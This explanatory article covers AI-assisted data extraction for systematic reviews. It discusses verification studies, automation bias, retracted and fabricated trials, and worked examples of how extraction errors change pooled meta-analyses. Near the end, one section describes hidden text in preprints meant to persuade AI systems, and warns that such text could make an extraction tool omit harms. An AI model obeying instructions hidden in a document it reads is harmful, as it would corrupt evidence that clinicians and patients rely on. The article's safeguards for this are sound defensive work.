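When AI extracts the data and a person verifies it, the main weakness is omissions. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* covers a two-year research programme with 51,352 extracted data points. Median accuracy was 100%, but median completeness was 92%. Completeness was lower for studies with several subgroups, a lot of data or non-significant findings. If AI tends to leave out results that show no clear effect, the pooled estimate will make treatments look better than they are, just as publication bias does. To prevent this, the checker has to search the trial report and its supplements whenever the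 AI enters "not reported" for an outcome.

**A person extracts and AI looks for mistakes.** This would suit teams that don't want AI to fill in the table, but the evidence for it is poor. Stewart-Evans and colleagues planted 39 errors in the human extraction for their planning policy review, including wrong dates and swapped rows and columns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found two. When it reviewed the original extraction, it suggested 53 changes, and a reviewer thought 12 might be improvements. The model had to check five documents at a time, and many of the items were loosely defined. A newer model might do much better with one trial report and precise definitions, but a team should test that by planting its own errors before relying on it.

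**AI and a person extract independently.** *Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi automated second reviewer* (2025) compares Elicit with human extraction on 602 values from 43 dermatology studies. Elicit was right 81.4% of the time and people 86.7%, and every value on which they agreed was correct. Elicit got about 112 values wrong and people about 80, so someone would have had to settle between 112 and 192 disagreements, depending on how often both were wrong about the same value. The accuracy of the agreed values may be overstated if the people who made the reference standard didn't recheck them.

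In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues recommend that AI replace the second extractor, and that a second person compare its answers with the first extractor's and settle the differences. The two tools they tested, Elicit and ChatGPT, scored between 88.8% and 92.2% on sensitivity and positive predictive value.

Much of the work of settling differences between AI and human answers comes from vague questions. *Hallucination vs interpretation* (Long, Boscardin and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human answers to 17 questions about each of 187 publications on AI in medical education. The answers differed in 769 of 3,179 cases, about three-quarters of them in interpretation or detail. The AI's answer was inaccurate in 1.5% of all cases and the human answer in 4.4%, although these figures rely on another LLM's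 checks. Long and colleagues suggest running the AI several times before people start work, because varying answers can reveal an ambiguous question that the team should rewrite.

**Two AI systems extract the data and a person settles differences.** This requires the least human work, but the two systems often fail on the same items. In the knee surgery test in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, the published counts imply that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both fell short on the same 45 of 384 items. Only about eight would have overlapped if their errors had been unrelated. A person still needs to check the outcomes that both systems mark as "not reported".

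### The largest test of verification

The best evidence on verification comes from Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. This study within reviews (SWAR) covered 9,341 data items from 63 studies in six ongoing systematic reviews. Reviewers extracted data from each study without AI. Separately, Claude extracted the data and a person verified its answers. Adjudicators who didn't know which method had produced which answers then compared the two versions.

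| | AI with human verification | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (95% confidence interval) | 91.0% (90.4% to 91.6%) | 89.0% (88.3% to 89.6%) |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Incorrect items | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors (95% confidence interval) | 2.5% (2.2% to 2.8%) | 2.7% (2.4% to 3.1%) |

The average study had 148 data items. At these rates, about 13 were wrong with AI and 16 without it, including about four major errors with either method. Missed items were the most common error with both methods, so human verification didn't eliminate omissions. A sensitivity of 89.4% would fall short of the 92% that Cochrane's CESAR study requires of a tool, though people working without AI had a lower sensitivity.

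The two-point advantage in accuracy is less certain than it looks, because the confidence intervals are as narrow as they would be if errors didn't cluster within studies. If the intraclass correlation were 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 147 × 0.1 = 15.7, and the margin of error around 91.0% would grow from 0.6 to about 2.3 percentage points. Comparing both methods on the same studies recovers some precision, but the study is better evidence that AI with verification is about as accurate as people than that it is more accurate.

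Grading the answers also required subjective judgement, as Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge. The two methods gave different answers for 22.8% of the items, but their error rates add up to only 20.0%. So the adjudicators must have accepted both answers for at least 2.8% of the items. Blinding kept them from favouring one method, but other adjudicators might have disagreed about which differences were errors.

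The researchers used Claude 2.1, Claude 3.0 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now more than two years old. Newer models generally extract data more accurately, so a checker today would probably have fewer errors to correct. The finished table may not improve by the same amount, because the remaining errors may be harder to spot and a checker who rarely finds one may become less careful.

The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, concluded that an LLM "can improve accuracy". The published version says only that AI assistance "may offer a viable, more efficient alternative", which fits the evidence better. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality and RTI International, one of Gartlehner's employers, funded the work.

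### How much time it saves

The AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study. This figure is approximate because, according to Gartlehner and colleagues, tracking time consistently was difficult. Saving 41 minutes on each of the 63 studies would total about 43 hours.

*Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* reports a smaller saving of 22 minutes per study. Extraction and human review together took less than 14 minutes, of which the AI used 26.6 seconds. Nearly all the remaining time was human checking, so a faster model would save almost no more time. A team that spends less time checking may leave more errors in the table.

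Teams also need time to write and test the instructions. If that takes 15 hours and AI then saves 41 minutes per trial, the team breaks even at 22 trials. For a review of ten trials, using AI would add about eight hours of work, unless the team can reuse instructions from an earlier review.

### Newer tests

*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (June 2026) is the protocol for a similar study with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The results don't seem to be available yet. The researchers plan to use 100 randomised trials in child health in Canada, with 70 data items per trial. In one team, one person will extract the data and another will verify them. In the other, one person will prompt Claude to extract the data and another will verify its output. The verifier will also remove phrases that would show a blinded adjudicator which answers came from AI.

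The study will also repeat the data extraction for 25 trials after a week and after a month, and test whether Claude can find errors in its own work. If Claude misses an error, the researchers will tell it which item to correct. Only Claude's unprompted attempt measures error detection, because in a real review nobody would know which items to point out.

The planned scoring has two weaknesses. The adjudicator will examine only the items on which the teams differ, so no one will notice an omission that both teams make. The protocol also counts a wrongly extracted value as a false negative, which lowers sensitivity but not positive predictive value. Claude could therefore enter many wrong numbers and still have a high positive predictive value. The listed outcomes don't include time, so the study won't show whether a newer model saves more time.

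Elicit reports a randomised non-inferiority trial of the tool it sells. Such a trial tests whether a new method is worse than the standard one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The company says 1.0% of the tool's values were hallucinations, matching the rate for experienced human reviewers across 5,100 data points. This is encouraging, but invented values are a small part of the problem, and a tool that left half the table blank could have the same hallucination rate. The company also claims 96% accuracy for methods, participants and interventions, but its announcement gives no figure for outcomes.

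### Why checkers accept wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it carefully enough. A person who sees "136 mmHg" in the AI's table and then finds 136 in the trial report may stop there, without noticing that the number belongs to the other arm of the trial. Someone who had to find the blood pressure result themselves would be more likely to read the column headings.

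Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how well people check extracted values. They recruited 2,784 online workers and showed each of them ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value that the researchers attributed to AI, though they had written the wrong ones themselves. How often people rejected a wrong value depended on the type of error:

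| Error in the suggested value | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Misspelt number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or emissions category | about 77% |
| Number that broke a rule in the instructions | 31% |

In a systematic review, the equivalent of breaking a rule would be a mistake like the one with hospital deaths in SELECT2. A checker would catch it only by comparing the entry with the definition of the outcome. Reviewers who know the subject would probably catch more of these mistakes than online workers would, but AI often makes this kind of mistake.

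People with a more favourable attitude to AI accepted more wrong values. Sceptical people were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct values. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference, and neither did showing people three wrong values or three correct ones at the start. When people also had to enter the correct number, they rejected fewer values, both wrong and correct, so their accuracy didn't suffer. But missed errors matter more in a review, because they may reach the pooled estimate, while a false alarm only requires a second look. So it makes sense to let checkers flag a value with one click and correct it later.

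The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the accepted errors people would have made anyway. AI suggestions can mislead people in some cases and still help on average. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), clinical research coordinators extracted details from trial protocols faster and more accurately with AI than without it.

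A second checker helps less if both checkers see the AI's answer. On the platform that Kosuri and colleagues built, two reviewers each correct the AI's answers without seeing the other's corrections, and a third person settles any differences. If each reviewer independently accepts 20% of the AI's errors, both accept only 4%. But if both tend to miss the same believable errors, they could both accept up to 20%, and the platform would mark those values as agreed. Kosuri and colleagues tested the AI's extraction but did not measure how many errors the reviewers catch.

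### Measuring and improving the checks

Source links save the checker some searching, but they don't necessarily reduce errors. In the 2019 trial of human extraction, verification was no more accurate with links than without. A link shows only the passage the AI chose, so the checker may miss a better result elsewhere in the report. When the AI answers "not reported", there is no passage to link to. The AI may also choose different passages when it is run again. When Lagisz and colleagues repeated their Elicit extractions, most of the values matched, but only 46% of the supporting quotations did.

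To find omissions, the team can have someone extract the data from a random sample of trials without seeing the AI's answers. The sample should consist of whole trials, because the person has to read a full report to notice that a result is missing. In the 400-value example, four of the 20 trials would contain 80 values. If the remaining errors were spread at random, the chance that the sample contained none of them would be about one in four with six errors in the table and about one in 25 with 14. Someone then has to check every difference between the person's data and the AI's against the trial report.

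A review team can directly measure how well a checker catches errors by planting some in the AI's table. Before the check, a colleague changes some values and keeps a list of the changes. The changes should resemble real AI errors, such as swapped arms, results from another time point, standard errors labelled as standard deviations, and real results replaced with "not reported".

Suppose the colleague plants 40 errors in the AI's table and the checker finds 32 of them, or 80%. The checker also finds 22 real errors. If the checker is equally good at finding real errors, the table originally had about 22 / 0.8 = 27.5 of them, so five or six remain. If the checker had found only 20 planted errors and 14 real ones, the original total would be about 14 / 0.5 = 28, and 14 would remain. Without the planted errors, the second result would look better, because the checker would have corrected only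 14 of the AI's answers instead of 22.

This estimate is rough, because the 95% confidence interval for 32 out of 40 runs from about 65% to 90%, so between two and 12 real errors could remain. Planting more errors would narrow the range, but a checker who keeps finding them may become unusually careful. Calculating the catch rate separately for each type of error also helps, since a checker can find nearly all the wrong digits but hardly any of the omissions. After the check, the colleague must correct every planted error that the checker missed.

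### Spending limited checking time

A team that can't check everything should start with the numbers that enter the meta-analysis. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted reviews, calls for people to explicitly verify values critical to the synthesis. It also calls for a record of which fields AI filled in and which ones people changed.

Suppose each of the 20 trials has eight outcome numbers and 12 descriptive facts. The AI makes 19 errors in the 160 outcome numbers and nine in the 240 descriptive facts. The team has time to check 160 values and catches 80% of the errors it looks at. The result depends on which values it chooses:

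| Values checked | Outcome errors left | Descriptive errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 160 chosen at random | about 13 | about 6 |
| All the outcome numbers | about 4 | 9 |

The second choice is clearly better for the pooled estimate. If even the outcome numbers are too many to check, the team can rank them by their influence on the result. The team should also check outcomes marked "not reported" and spend extra time on trials with many subgroups or several similar tables, where omissions are more likely.

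Some systems choose which values people check. In *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026), people review the values the AI rates as low or medium confidence, usually no more than 10% of the total. The paper reports that these flags caught most of the inaccurate values. In the 400-value example, 40 flagged values might contain 20 of the 28 errors. Even if the checker corrected all 20, eight errors would remain among the 360 values nobody checked.

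*Automated Quality Assurance for LLM-Assisted Evidence Extraction in Systematic Reviews* estimates that checking only the values flagged as uncertain takes 33.2% less effort than checking every field, with an overall accuracy of 98.2%. The estimate comes from replaying past extractions and assumes that people correct every error they are shown, but in practice checkers miss some. A team using flags still needs to check a sample of the unflagged values.

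## Checking whether the trial report itself can be trusted

A person who checks an AI's entries against the trial report assumes the report is true. If the trialists made up the data, a perfect extraction puts false numbers into the meta-analysis and the checker finds nothing to correct. A risk-of-bias assessment may not catch this either, because it judges the methods the report describes, and the statistician Jack Wilkinson points out in *Systematic Reviews and Corrections and Retractions* that many fake trials describe sound methods.

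Someone who reads a whole report to extract the data has some chance of noticing that the two arms are suspiciously alike, or that the number of patients changes between tables. An AI system asked for specific numbers will usually return only those, and the person verifying them may read only the passages it links to. Human readers aren't a reliable safeguard, since many reviews done without AI have included false data. But a team that gives extraction to AI loses even this chance of noticing problems, so it should check the trials' trustworthiness as a separate step.

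### How retracted trials distort reviews

Journals retract papers they no longer trust, whether because of fraud or honest error. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (*BMJ*, 2025), Xu, Fan and colleagues measured how retracted trials affect systematic reviews. They searched the Retraction Watch database and found 1,330 retracted randomised trials. Meta-analyses in 847 systematic reviews had included 312 of them. The researchers reproduced 3,902 of these meta-analyses from their published data, then removed the retracted trials and repeated the calculations.

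| Change after removing retracted trials | Meta-analyses | Adjusted share (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect changed direction | 392 | 8.4% (6.8% to 10.1%) |
| Result gained or lost statistical significance | 692 | 16.0% (14.2% to 17.9%) |
| Both | 218 | 3.9% (2.5% to 5.2%) |
| Size of effect changed by more than 50% | 659 | 15.7% (13.5% to 17.9%) |

The shares are adjusted for the same trials and reviews appearing many times, so they are lower than simple division would give. They apply only to meta-analyses with at least one retracted trial. For comparison, in Xu's 2022 study of extraction errors, correcting the errors changed the significance of 6.6% of the affected meta-analyses. A retracted trial therefore seems to affect a meta-analysis more than a typical set of extraction errors does, though extraction errors are far more common.

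Most of the 218 meta-analyses that changed in both ways probably lost all their evidence rather than reversing. Xu and colleagues treated a meta-analysis as a special case of this change if every trial in it had been retracted, which was true of 205 of the 4,095 they tried to reproduce. Small meta-analyses were more vulnerable than large ones. Results on harms changed direction more often (11.6%) than results on benefits (8.0%).

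Of the 847 reviews that included retracted trials, 324 came out after a journal had already retracted at least one of those trials, so some of the problem was avoidable. A retraction database couldn't have warned the other reviewers, because they published before the retractions. Half of the retractions came more than 21 months after the trial was published.

The 218 meta-analyses came from 68 reviews, and 157 guideline documents drew on those reviews, including 89 clinical practice guidelines and 42 consensus statements. The recommendations in these documents were not necessarily wrong. One of the reviews compared drugs for nausea after surgery. Across all 19 trials, patients given droperidol had 1.36 times the risk of nausea of those given granisetron (1.05 to 1.77). Across the three trials that remained after the retractions, they had 0.94 times the risk (0.67 to 1.33). A 2014 guideline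 cited the review but didn't use this result. It described the safety of anti-nausea drugs as well established, but all eight trials behind the review's estimate of dizziness with droperidol were later removed because they had been retracted.

### The ivermectin trials

Around the start of 2021, the researcher Andrew Hill presented a meta-analysis of ivermectin, a drug for parasitic infections, as a treatment for COVID-19. It found a risk ratio for death of 0.17 (0.08 to 0.35), an 83% reduction. NEJM's *The Rise and Fall of Ivermectin* (2022), by the journal editor Paul Sax, reports that Hill had asked the researchers who ran the largest trial about their data, and they repeatedly assured him it was sound. After Hill's team added more trials, the reduction shrank to 56%, still highly significant, and Sax's journal published the paper.

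One of the trials was an Egyptian study by Elgazzar and colleagues, published only as a preprint. It was among the largest ivermectin trials at the time and reported that ivermectin reduced deaths by more than 90%. In one comparison, two patients died with ivermectin and 20 without it. An AI system or a person could have copied those counts correctly.

Outsiders found the problems when they obtained the raw data. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Ivermectin*, some patients appeared to have died before the trial started, and other patients' records repeated in blocks of four, as if someone had copied and pasted them. The preprint server withdrew the study on 14 July 2021, citing plagiarism and anomalies in the data.

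Hill retracted the meta-analysis, and his team published a new one, *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022), which separated the trials by quality. The risk ratio for death was 0.08 (0.02 to 0.35) in the suspect trial and 0.96 (0.56 to 1.66) in the trials at low risk of bias. The apparent benefit had depended largely on the suspect trial and on poor-quality trials.

A fixed-effect calculation from those two results shows how much one false trial can change the pooled result. The suspect trial would get only 13% of the weight because its confidence interval is so wide, but adding it would move the risk ratio from 0.96 to 0.70. The treatment would then seem to prevent three deaths in ten instead of almost none, though the pooled confidence interval (0.42 to 1.17) would still include no effect.

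Other reviewers handled the withdrawal less well. Cruciani admits in *Correction* that his team submitted a review containing the Egyptian trial in August 2021, unaware that the server had withdrawn it the month before. A team should therefore repeat its retraction search just before submitting. Another team reported that its results barely changed without the trial, but *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* found that the team had also added data from three other studies and dropped a fourth without saying so. Reviewers can show what a suspect trial contributed only if they remove it and change nothing else.

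### What reviewers can check

*INSPECT-SR* is a tool for judging whether a randomised trial is trustworthy. It has 21 checks: three on retractions and other notices, five on the trial's conduct and transparency, two on text and figures, and 11 on the results. Reviewers then rate the trial as raising no, some or serious concerns, without having to prove misconduct.

The tool's developers recommend that two reviewers apply it independently before anyone extracts data, and that the team ask the trial's authors about anything unclear. The team should exclude trials with serious concerns and test whether the pooled result depends on trials with some concerns.

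Cochrane (2026) expects review teams to search for retractions in sources such as Retraction Watch and to report that they did. It has also begun tagging retracted studies in CENTRAL, its database of trials. Finding no retraction is only weak evidence that a trial can be trusted, because journals take years to retract many problematic trials and never retract others.

**Registration.** Reviewers compare the article with the trial's registry record. Warning signs include registration after recruitment began, or a record whose dates, treatments or outcomes differ from the article's. Late registration may just be carelessness, but it still means nobody can confirm what the researchers originally planned.

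Reviewers can check whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. Apgar scores, which rate a newborn's condition, are whole numbers, so the mean for 30 babies must be a whole number divided by 30. A total of 256 gives 8.53 and 257 gives 8.57, so a mean of 8.55 is impossible. The same check works for percentages, since no count out of 30 rounds to 35%. Before drawing conclusions, a reviewer should look for missing patients, because 29 babies with a total of 248 do have a mean of 8.55. For means with two decimals, the check stops working at about 100 patients, because every value is then possible.

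**Baseline tables.** Randomisation should leave the arms similar at the start, with some chance differences. If a trial compares its arms on 20 unrelated measurements, about one P value should be above 0.95. Ten such values would suggest that someone invented the table. This evidence is weaker if the measurements are related, as height and weight are, or if the method of randomisation deliberately balances the arms. An implausibly small standard deviation may be a mislabelled standard error rather than invented data.

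The same values may appear in different arms of a trial, or in trials that supposedly enrolled different people. Reviewers are well placed to notice this duplication because they have all the trials side by side.

In his slides, Wilkinson applies a draft of INSPECT-SR to a pregnancy trial that fails several checks. A journal had retracted the trial, and its senior author had more than 50 notices on Retraction Watch. The recruitment dates and the description of the control treatment differed between the registry and the trial report. Some mean Apgar scores were impossible given the size of the trial arms, and several risk ratios were almost identical to those in another trial by the same group. Any one of these problems might be an honest mistake, but together they justify serious concerns.

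### How many trials fail

While developing the tool, Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025) had volunteers try 72 possible checks on 95 trials from 50 Cochrane reviews (*Assessing the feasibility and impact of clinical trial trustworthiness checks*). The volunteers had some concerns about the authenticity of 25% of the trials and serious concerns about 6%. These concerns were unrelated to the reviews' risk-of-bias or GRADE ratings, which supports checking trustworthiness separately.

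These percentages don't measure how many trials are fake. Many of the checks were hard to understand or carry out, and Wilkinson and colleagues think this made some volunteers too suspicious. Removing every trial that raised concerns would have left 22% of the meta-analyses with no trials, partly because the study included only small meta-analyses and 54% of them had just one trial.

In practice, too, strict checklists can leave a review with few trials. *Intrauterine human chorionic gonadotropin administration before embryo transfer (IHABT)*, a review of a hormone treatment for infertility, had patient-level data from eight trials and excluded one because of its history of retractions. For another 14 trials it had only the published reports, and all 14 failed a different checklist, TRACT, often because of missing or late registration. Some of those trials may be genuine. Reporting the pooled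 result with and without them shows readers how much excluding them changes it.

### How well AI does the checks

*Authoring and Management of Transparent Research Integrity Assessments* (Markovic, Indukuri and colleagues, 2026) introduces INSPECT-AI, a tool that automates four of the 21 checks. An LLM, Gemini 2.0 Flash, finds the registration number and recruitment dates in the report. Ordinary software looks up the trial in registries, Retraction Watch and PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers. Fixed rules then suggest an answer, which a reviewer accepts or overrides. For example, the tool flags a concern if recruitment began before registration.

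Thirteen volunteers and members of the research team made 140 assessments of 95 papers. The table shows how often a reviewer's answer differed from the tool's and how often reviewers of the same paper agreed with each other.

| Question | Reviewer differed from the tool | Reviewers agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Is the trial retracted? | 11 of 129 (8.5%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| Is there another notice about it? | 5 of 127 (3.9%) | 16 of 19 (84%) |
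| Do the team's other studies raise concerns? | 20 of 128 (15.6%) | 17 of 18 (94%) |
| Are there concerns about registration? | 34 of 130 (26.2%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |

The first column isn't an error rate, because reviewers saw the tool's suggestion before answering and may have accepted some wrong ones. Reviewers of the same paper disagreed in three of 18 cases about whether a journal had retracted the trial, even though this is a matter of fact. Markovic and colleagues suspect that some reviewers relied on the tool and didn't check the publisher's website, which the tool often can't access. Reviewers disagreed about registration so often that there is no clear standard to score the tool against.

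A newer model might find dates more reliably, but it wouldn't fix gaps in the databases or confusion between people with the same name. In one case, the tool flagged a trial because a computer engineer who shared an author's name was listed on Retraction Watch. The tool costs less than ten cents per paper, and looking up every included trial by hand is tedious. It therefore makes sense to let software search for retractions and registry records, as long as a person confirms each match and also checks the publisher's page.

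None of the four automated checks examines the trial's results. Ordinary code can test for impossible means, inconsistent totals and baseline differences, and the package bayesma already includes several such checks. An LLM could supply the numbers by copying the baseline table. But if it misread 8.57 as 8.55, a genuine trial would fail the check, so someone should look up every flagged number in the trial report before the team questions the trial.

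There is little evidence that LLMs can make the broader judgements. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) concludes that LLMs aren't reliable on their own for judging whether trial reports follow CONSORT, the standard reporting guideline. Judging adherence is also different from judging trustworthiness, since a false report can follow the guideline perfectly.

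### Text that only the AI reads

In 2025, journalists found preprints containing text, invisible to human readers, that was meant to persuade AI systems to review the papers favourably. It was aimed at peer reviewers who used AI, but similar text could also affect extraction tools. An LLM receives the trial report and the systematic reviewer's instructions together as text, so it may treat a sentence in the report as an instruction. Hidden text in a trial report might lead it to leave out a harm or give a more favourable result.

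The basic safeguard is to compare the text the machine read with the visible page. Software can flag any passage that appears in only one of them for a person to check. Most differences will be harmless, such as conversion errors or image descriptions for blind readers. The person verifying the outcome numbers should also find each one on the page itself, not in the converted text. If a hidden passage is addressed to AI systems, the team has reason to doubt the whole trial and should report the passage to the journal as well as correct the extraction.

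## Tracing a wrong number into the pooled result

Wrong numbers do harm mainly by changing the pooled estimate. Many barely change it, whether a trialist invented them or an AI system misread them, but others can make an inconclusive review appear to show a clear benefit, sometimes without triggering the usual statistical warnings.

### A standard error entered as a standard deviation

The invented blood pressure trial had 50 patients per arm, a standard deviation of 10 and a mean difference of −2 mmHg. Suppose a review combines it with four more trials of the same size and standard deviation, each with a mean difference of 0. Every trial has a standard error of 2, so each gets a weight of 1/2² = 0.25. The pooled difference is −0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.15 to 1.35, so the reviewers can't tell whether the drug lowers blood pressure.

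Suppose an AI system enters the standard error of each arm's mean in the first trial, 1.41, as the standard deviation, but enters everything else correctly.

| | Correct data | With the error |
|---|---|---|
| First trial: standard deviation | 10 | 1.41 |
| First trial: standard error of the difference | 2 | 0.28 |
| First trial: weight | 0.25 | 12.5 |
| First trial: share of total weight | 20% | 93% |
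| Pooled difference | −0.40 | −1.85 |
| 95% confidence interval | −2.15 to 1.35 | −2.39 to −1.32 |

(The second column uses the unrounded value, 1.414.) The drug now seems to lower blood pressure by almost 2 mmHg, and the interval is narrow. Because imprecision can lower a GRADE rating, the reviewers might also rate this false result as more certain than the correct one.

The first trial's weight is 50 times too high because the standard deviation is too small by a factor of √50, and the weight is inversely proportional to its square. In general, this mistake multiplies a trial's weight by the number of patients per arm, so it does more damage in larger trials.

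Tendal and colleagues found that people make this mistake too. In the figures Gulikers examined, error bars could show a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval, and AI models often left out the standard deviation or got it wrong.

### Why the heterogeneity test misses it

The first trial now seems to show a precise benefit that none of the other four found, so one might expect the heterogeneity test to detect a problem. The test uses a statistic called Q, the sum over all trials of weight × (trial estimate − pooled estimate)². If the trials differ only by chance, Q should be around the number of trials minus one (the degrees of freedom), which is 4 here. With the error:

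- first trial: 12.5 × (−2 + 1.85)² = 0.27
- other four trials: 4 × 0.25 × (0 + 1.85)² = 3.43
- Q = 3.70, which gives P = 0.45 and an I² of 0%

The first trial has so much weight that the pooled estimate is close to its result. The other four trials each have a confidence interval from −3.92 to 3.92, which is too wide to conflict with that estimate. The first trial's mean difference would have to be about −2.9 before the P value for heterogeneity fell below 0.10, a common threshold for this test.

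A random-effects model may not help either. The DerSimonian-Laird method, long the standard, estimates Tau² from how far Q exceeds its degrees of freedom. Here Q is below 4, so Tau² is zero and the pooled result is still −1.85 (−2.39 to −1.32).

Restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which Lin and Yeh use in their automated system, does better, giving a Tau² of about 0.73 and a pooled difference of −1.19 (−2.55 to 0.17). The difference is still three times the correct estimate, but its interval includes zero. A software setting could therefore determine whether the review reports a clear benefit.

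### Why the share of wrong values says little

The meta-analysis uses 30 numbers from the five trials: the mean, standard deviation and number of patients for each of ten arms. The table shows how different mistakes in those numbers would affect a fixed-effect result.

| Mistake | Wrong values out of 30 | Pooled difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.40 (−2.15 to 1.35) |
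| 49 patients instead of 50 in every arm | 10 | −0.40 (−2.17 to 1.37) |
| Means swapped between the arms of the first trial | 2 | 0.40 (−1.35 to 2.15) |
| Standard error as standard deviation, one arm of the first trial | 1 | −0.66 (−2.26 to 0.95) |
| Standard error as standard deviation, both arms of the first trial | 2 | −1.85 (−2.39 to −1.32) |
| Standard error as standard deviation, both arms of another trial | 2 | −0.04 (−0.57 to 0.50) |

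An AI tool that got only two-thirds of the values right could leave the pooled result almost unchanged, while one that got 93% right could create a false benefit. The same mistake in one of the other four trials would make the evidence that the drug does almost nothing look strong. An accuracy score counts every value equally, but an error's effect on the conclusion depends on its size, how it changes the trial's weight and how close the result already is to a different conclusion.

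The mistake does much less harm when it affects only one arm, because the other arm's correct standard deviation still contributes most of the standard error. But an AI system that misreads a table's footnote will probably make the mistake in both arms.

Human errors vary just as much in importance. Gulikers found errors in 14 of the 965 values (about 1.5%) that people had extracted for a published meta-analysis. Some were small errors in the number of participants, which matter much less than a swapped row. Xu and colleagues also found human errors in published reviews, but correcting them seldom changed a result's statistical significance.

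### Swapped arms, missing trials and rare events

Swapping the arms of the first blood pressure trial changes the sign of the pooled difference, but the result is inconclusive either way. A swap matters more when the evidence only just supports a conclusion. Take the earlier example of five trials, each with 15 deaths among 100 treated patients and 20 among 100 controls. Their pooled risk ratio of 0.75 (0.57 to 0.98) suggests that the treatment reduces deaths. Two mistakes would change that conclusion:

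- If the AI swaps the deaths in one trial, the risk ratio becomes 0.84 (0.64 to 1.11).
- If it misses one trial entirely, the risk ratio stays at 0.75 but the interval widens to 0.55 to 1.02.

The swap does more damage because the trial then counts as evidence against the treatment. The heterogeneity test doesn't detect it (P = 0.60), since trials of this size often differ that much by chance.

Omitting trials also biases the estimate if the AI misses some kinds of result more often than others. Suppose it overlooks two of the four blood pressure trials that found no difference. The pooled difference then moves from −0.40 to −0.67 (−2.93 to 1.60). The drug looks more effective than it should, although the interval is wider, so this mistake doesn't create false precision.

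When events are rare, an error in one patient can change whether a pooled result is statistically significant. Suppose five trials with 100 patients per arm found 13 serious bleeds with a drug and four with placebo, spread fairly evenly across the trials. The Mantel-Haenszel risk ratio is 3.25 (95% CI 1.07 to 9.90). If the AI misses one of the 13 bleeds, the risk ratio becomes 3.00 (0.97 to 9.24), which is no longer significant. The two estimates are nearly the same, so reviewers would be wrong to describe the first as a harm and the second as "no difference".

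### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Errors in opposite directions partly cancel when trials are pooled. Suppose an AI system gets every trial's mean difference wrong by 1 mmHg, in a random direction. Across five equally weighted trials, the typical error in the pooled difference is 1/√5 = 0.45 mmHg, and across 20 it is 0.22 mmHg. If every error is in the same direction, the pooled difference is wrong by 1 mmHg however many trials there are. Adding trials then makes the result more misleading, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value.

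A vague instruction can easily cause this kind of error. In the invented trial, the mean difference was −5 mmHg at 6 months and −2 mmHg at 12 months. If the AI took the 6-month result instead of the 12-month result from every trial, and the gap was always the same, the pooled difference would be 3 mmHg too low. Q would be unchanged because the trial results would be just as far apart as before.

Errors in a trial's weight don't cancel in the same way. Suppose the first trial's standard deviation is too small by a factor of √50 and another trial's is too large by the same factor. The first trial still has almost all the weight, and the pooled difference is −1.89.

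If the AI makes the same standard deviation mistake in all five trials, the weights stay equal and the pooled difference is still −0.40, but the interval shrinks to −0.65 to −0.15. This is another false benefit, but it is easier to detect because Q rises to 40 and I² to 90%. The small differences between the trials now look far too large to be chance. With DerSimonian-Laird, the interval widens to −1.18 to 0.38 and includes zero again.

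### The same mistake across many reviews

The retracted trials that Xu and colleagues traced had each entered at least 2.7 reviews on average. If review teams all use the same AI model, one misread table could therefore affect several reviews.

Suppose 20 reviews include the same trial, and the chance of extracting its main result wrongly is 5%. If 20 teams make errors independently, one review will be wrong on average, and it will stand out because the others disagree with it. If all 20 use a model that always gives the same answer, the average is still one, but there is a 95% chance that no review is wrong and a 5% chance that all of them are. If all of them are wrong, guideline authors who compare the reviews will not detect the error, because every review will report the same number.

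This is a worst case, because the same model often gives different answers on different runs, teams write different instructions, and people may correct some of the errors. Using different models would also help, but only if they make different mistakes.

Evidence suggests that different models often fail on the same items. In the knee surgery test, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro fell short on the same items far more often than chance would explain. Gulikers found a similar pattern with four models from three companies. On the 17 papers where the models kept choosing the wrong condition, their F1 scores were only 0.40–0.48. Specifying the exact condition, outcome and comparison for each row raised the scores to 0.77–0.89.

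That result probably exaggerates how similar the models are. Gulikers chose the 17 papers because the models kept failing on them, and suspects that the original instruction encouraged every model to extract too many rows. Models from different companies can therefore make the same errors because they were given the same instruction.

Two models can also fail on the same item without entering the same wrong number. For example, nearly all the errors that GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus shared on the prostate cancer trials were omissions. If several reviews omit the same result, comparing them won't reveal the omission. No study seems to have measured how often different models enter the same wrong number in a medical meta-analysis.

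Models may also make similar judgements. According to *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models tended to emphasise the same limitations of cancer studies, while experts generally gave different, complementary ones. Two models may therefore add less to a risk-of-bias assessment than two people.

### What happened when researchers pooled AI-extracted data

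Researchers have rarely checked whether AI extraction changes a pooled result. One of the most detailed tests comes from agriculture. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* repeats a 2015 intercropping analysis of whether two crops use land more efficiently when their growing seasons overlap less.

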